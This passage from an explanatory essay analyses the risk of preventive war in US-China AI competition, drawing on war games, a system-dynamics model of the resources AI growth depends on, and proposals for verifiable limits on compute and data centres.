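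Large data centres are hard to hide, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, because they use so much power and give off so much heat. Destroying them without starting a war would be much harder than finding them, because an attacker would need to hit dozens of sites in a country with nuclear weapons and couldn't plausibly deny having done it.

### What people do in war games

MIRI describes two tabletop exercises about AI, in which participants played the decision-makers and discussed their moves. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects secretly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The writer had not seen a game in which spying, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development, but admits that the sample is small.

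This agrees with the calculation about data centres, but it's weak evidence. In such games a facilitator usually decides how much damage an attack does, so if the facilitator believes sabotage only causes delays, it will only cause delays in the game. The players also know nobody will die, so they may take risks that a president wouldn't, or give up less easily than a frightened government would.

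Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds, has a longer record. In 2024 its organisers published lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between teams were often destabilising, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and teams sometimes reached international agreements, though these were often fragile. These lessons are the organisers' impressions, not the results of a controlled comparison. To find out whether threats of sabotage make war more or less likely, researchers would need to run the same scenario many times with and without such threats, using players with government experience and rules about damage set in advance by independent experts.

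### A model of two states competing

Clancy and Naugle, at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, use a different method called system dynamics. In this method, researchers diagram the important quantities in a system, with arrows showing which affects which. They then write an equation for each connection, and a computer calculates how the system changes over time.

In the 2026 model, a country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers to expand its AI. When one of these runs short, the government or its companies invest in more of it, but new supply takes time to arrive, so growth stalls if they wait too long. A rival's growing AI power makes the government feel threatened, so it invests more at home and may also try to damage the rival's supplies. The rival has the same choices, so each side's effort to feel safe can provoke the other. Clancy and Naugle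 expect AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, growing fast at first and then more slowly as resources run out.

So far this model is only a diagram, with no equations or simulation behind it, so the S-shaped curve is an assumption intended for later testing. The model also measures a country's AI power largely by its total compute. It leaves out better algorithms and more efficient chips, which could let a country keep improving its AI after running short of electricity.

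Even without equations, the model suggests that an attack's effect depends on whether it hits power or chips. Suppose a country has enough chips to use 10 GW and can supply 14 GW to its data centres. Losing 3 GW of supply would not reduce its computing, but losing chips that use 3 GW would cut it by 30 percent. China also has more power than its chips can use, so attacks on its power stations would do little to slow its AI unless they blacked out the data centres. The United States has much less power to spare, so losing either power or chips could slow its AI. A working simulation could estimate how these effects change as each country removes its shortages.

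### What the two governments could agree on

Talks can reduce the danger of preventive war if they let each side check what the other is doing. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise, since neither government wanted AI to make those decisions. The agreement included no inspections and didn't limit how quickly either country could develop AI.

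To solve Fearon's problem, an agreement would have to limit the shift in power itself. The two governments could, for example, cap the compute used in any one training run, declare their large data centres and let inspectors check how the chips were being used. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting such inspections. MIRI points out that this reasoning is partly circular, because the threat must be believable to bring about inspections, but a state needs those inspections to know when to carry it out.

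One way around this would be to start by limiting things each side can already see, such as the number and size of data centres. Such a limit would be crude, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it. But it could slow the shift in power enough for the declining side to prefer waiting, which often prevents war in the bargaining models.
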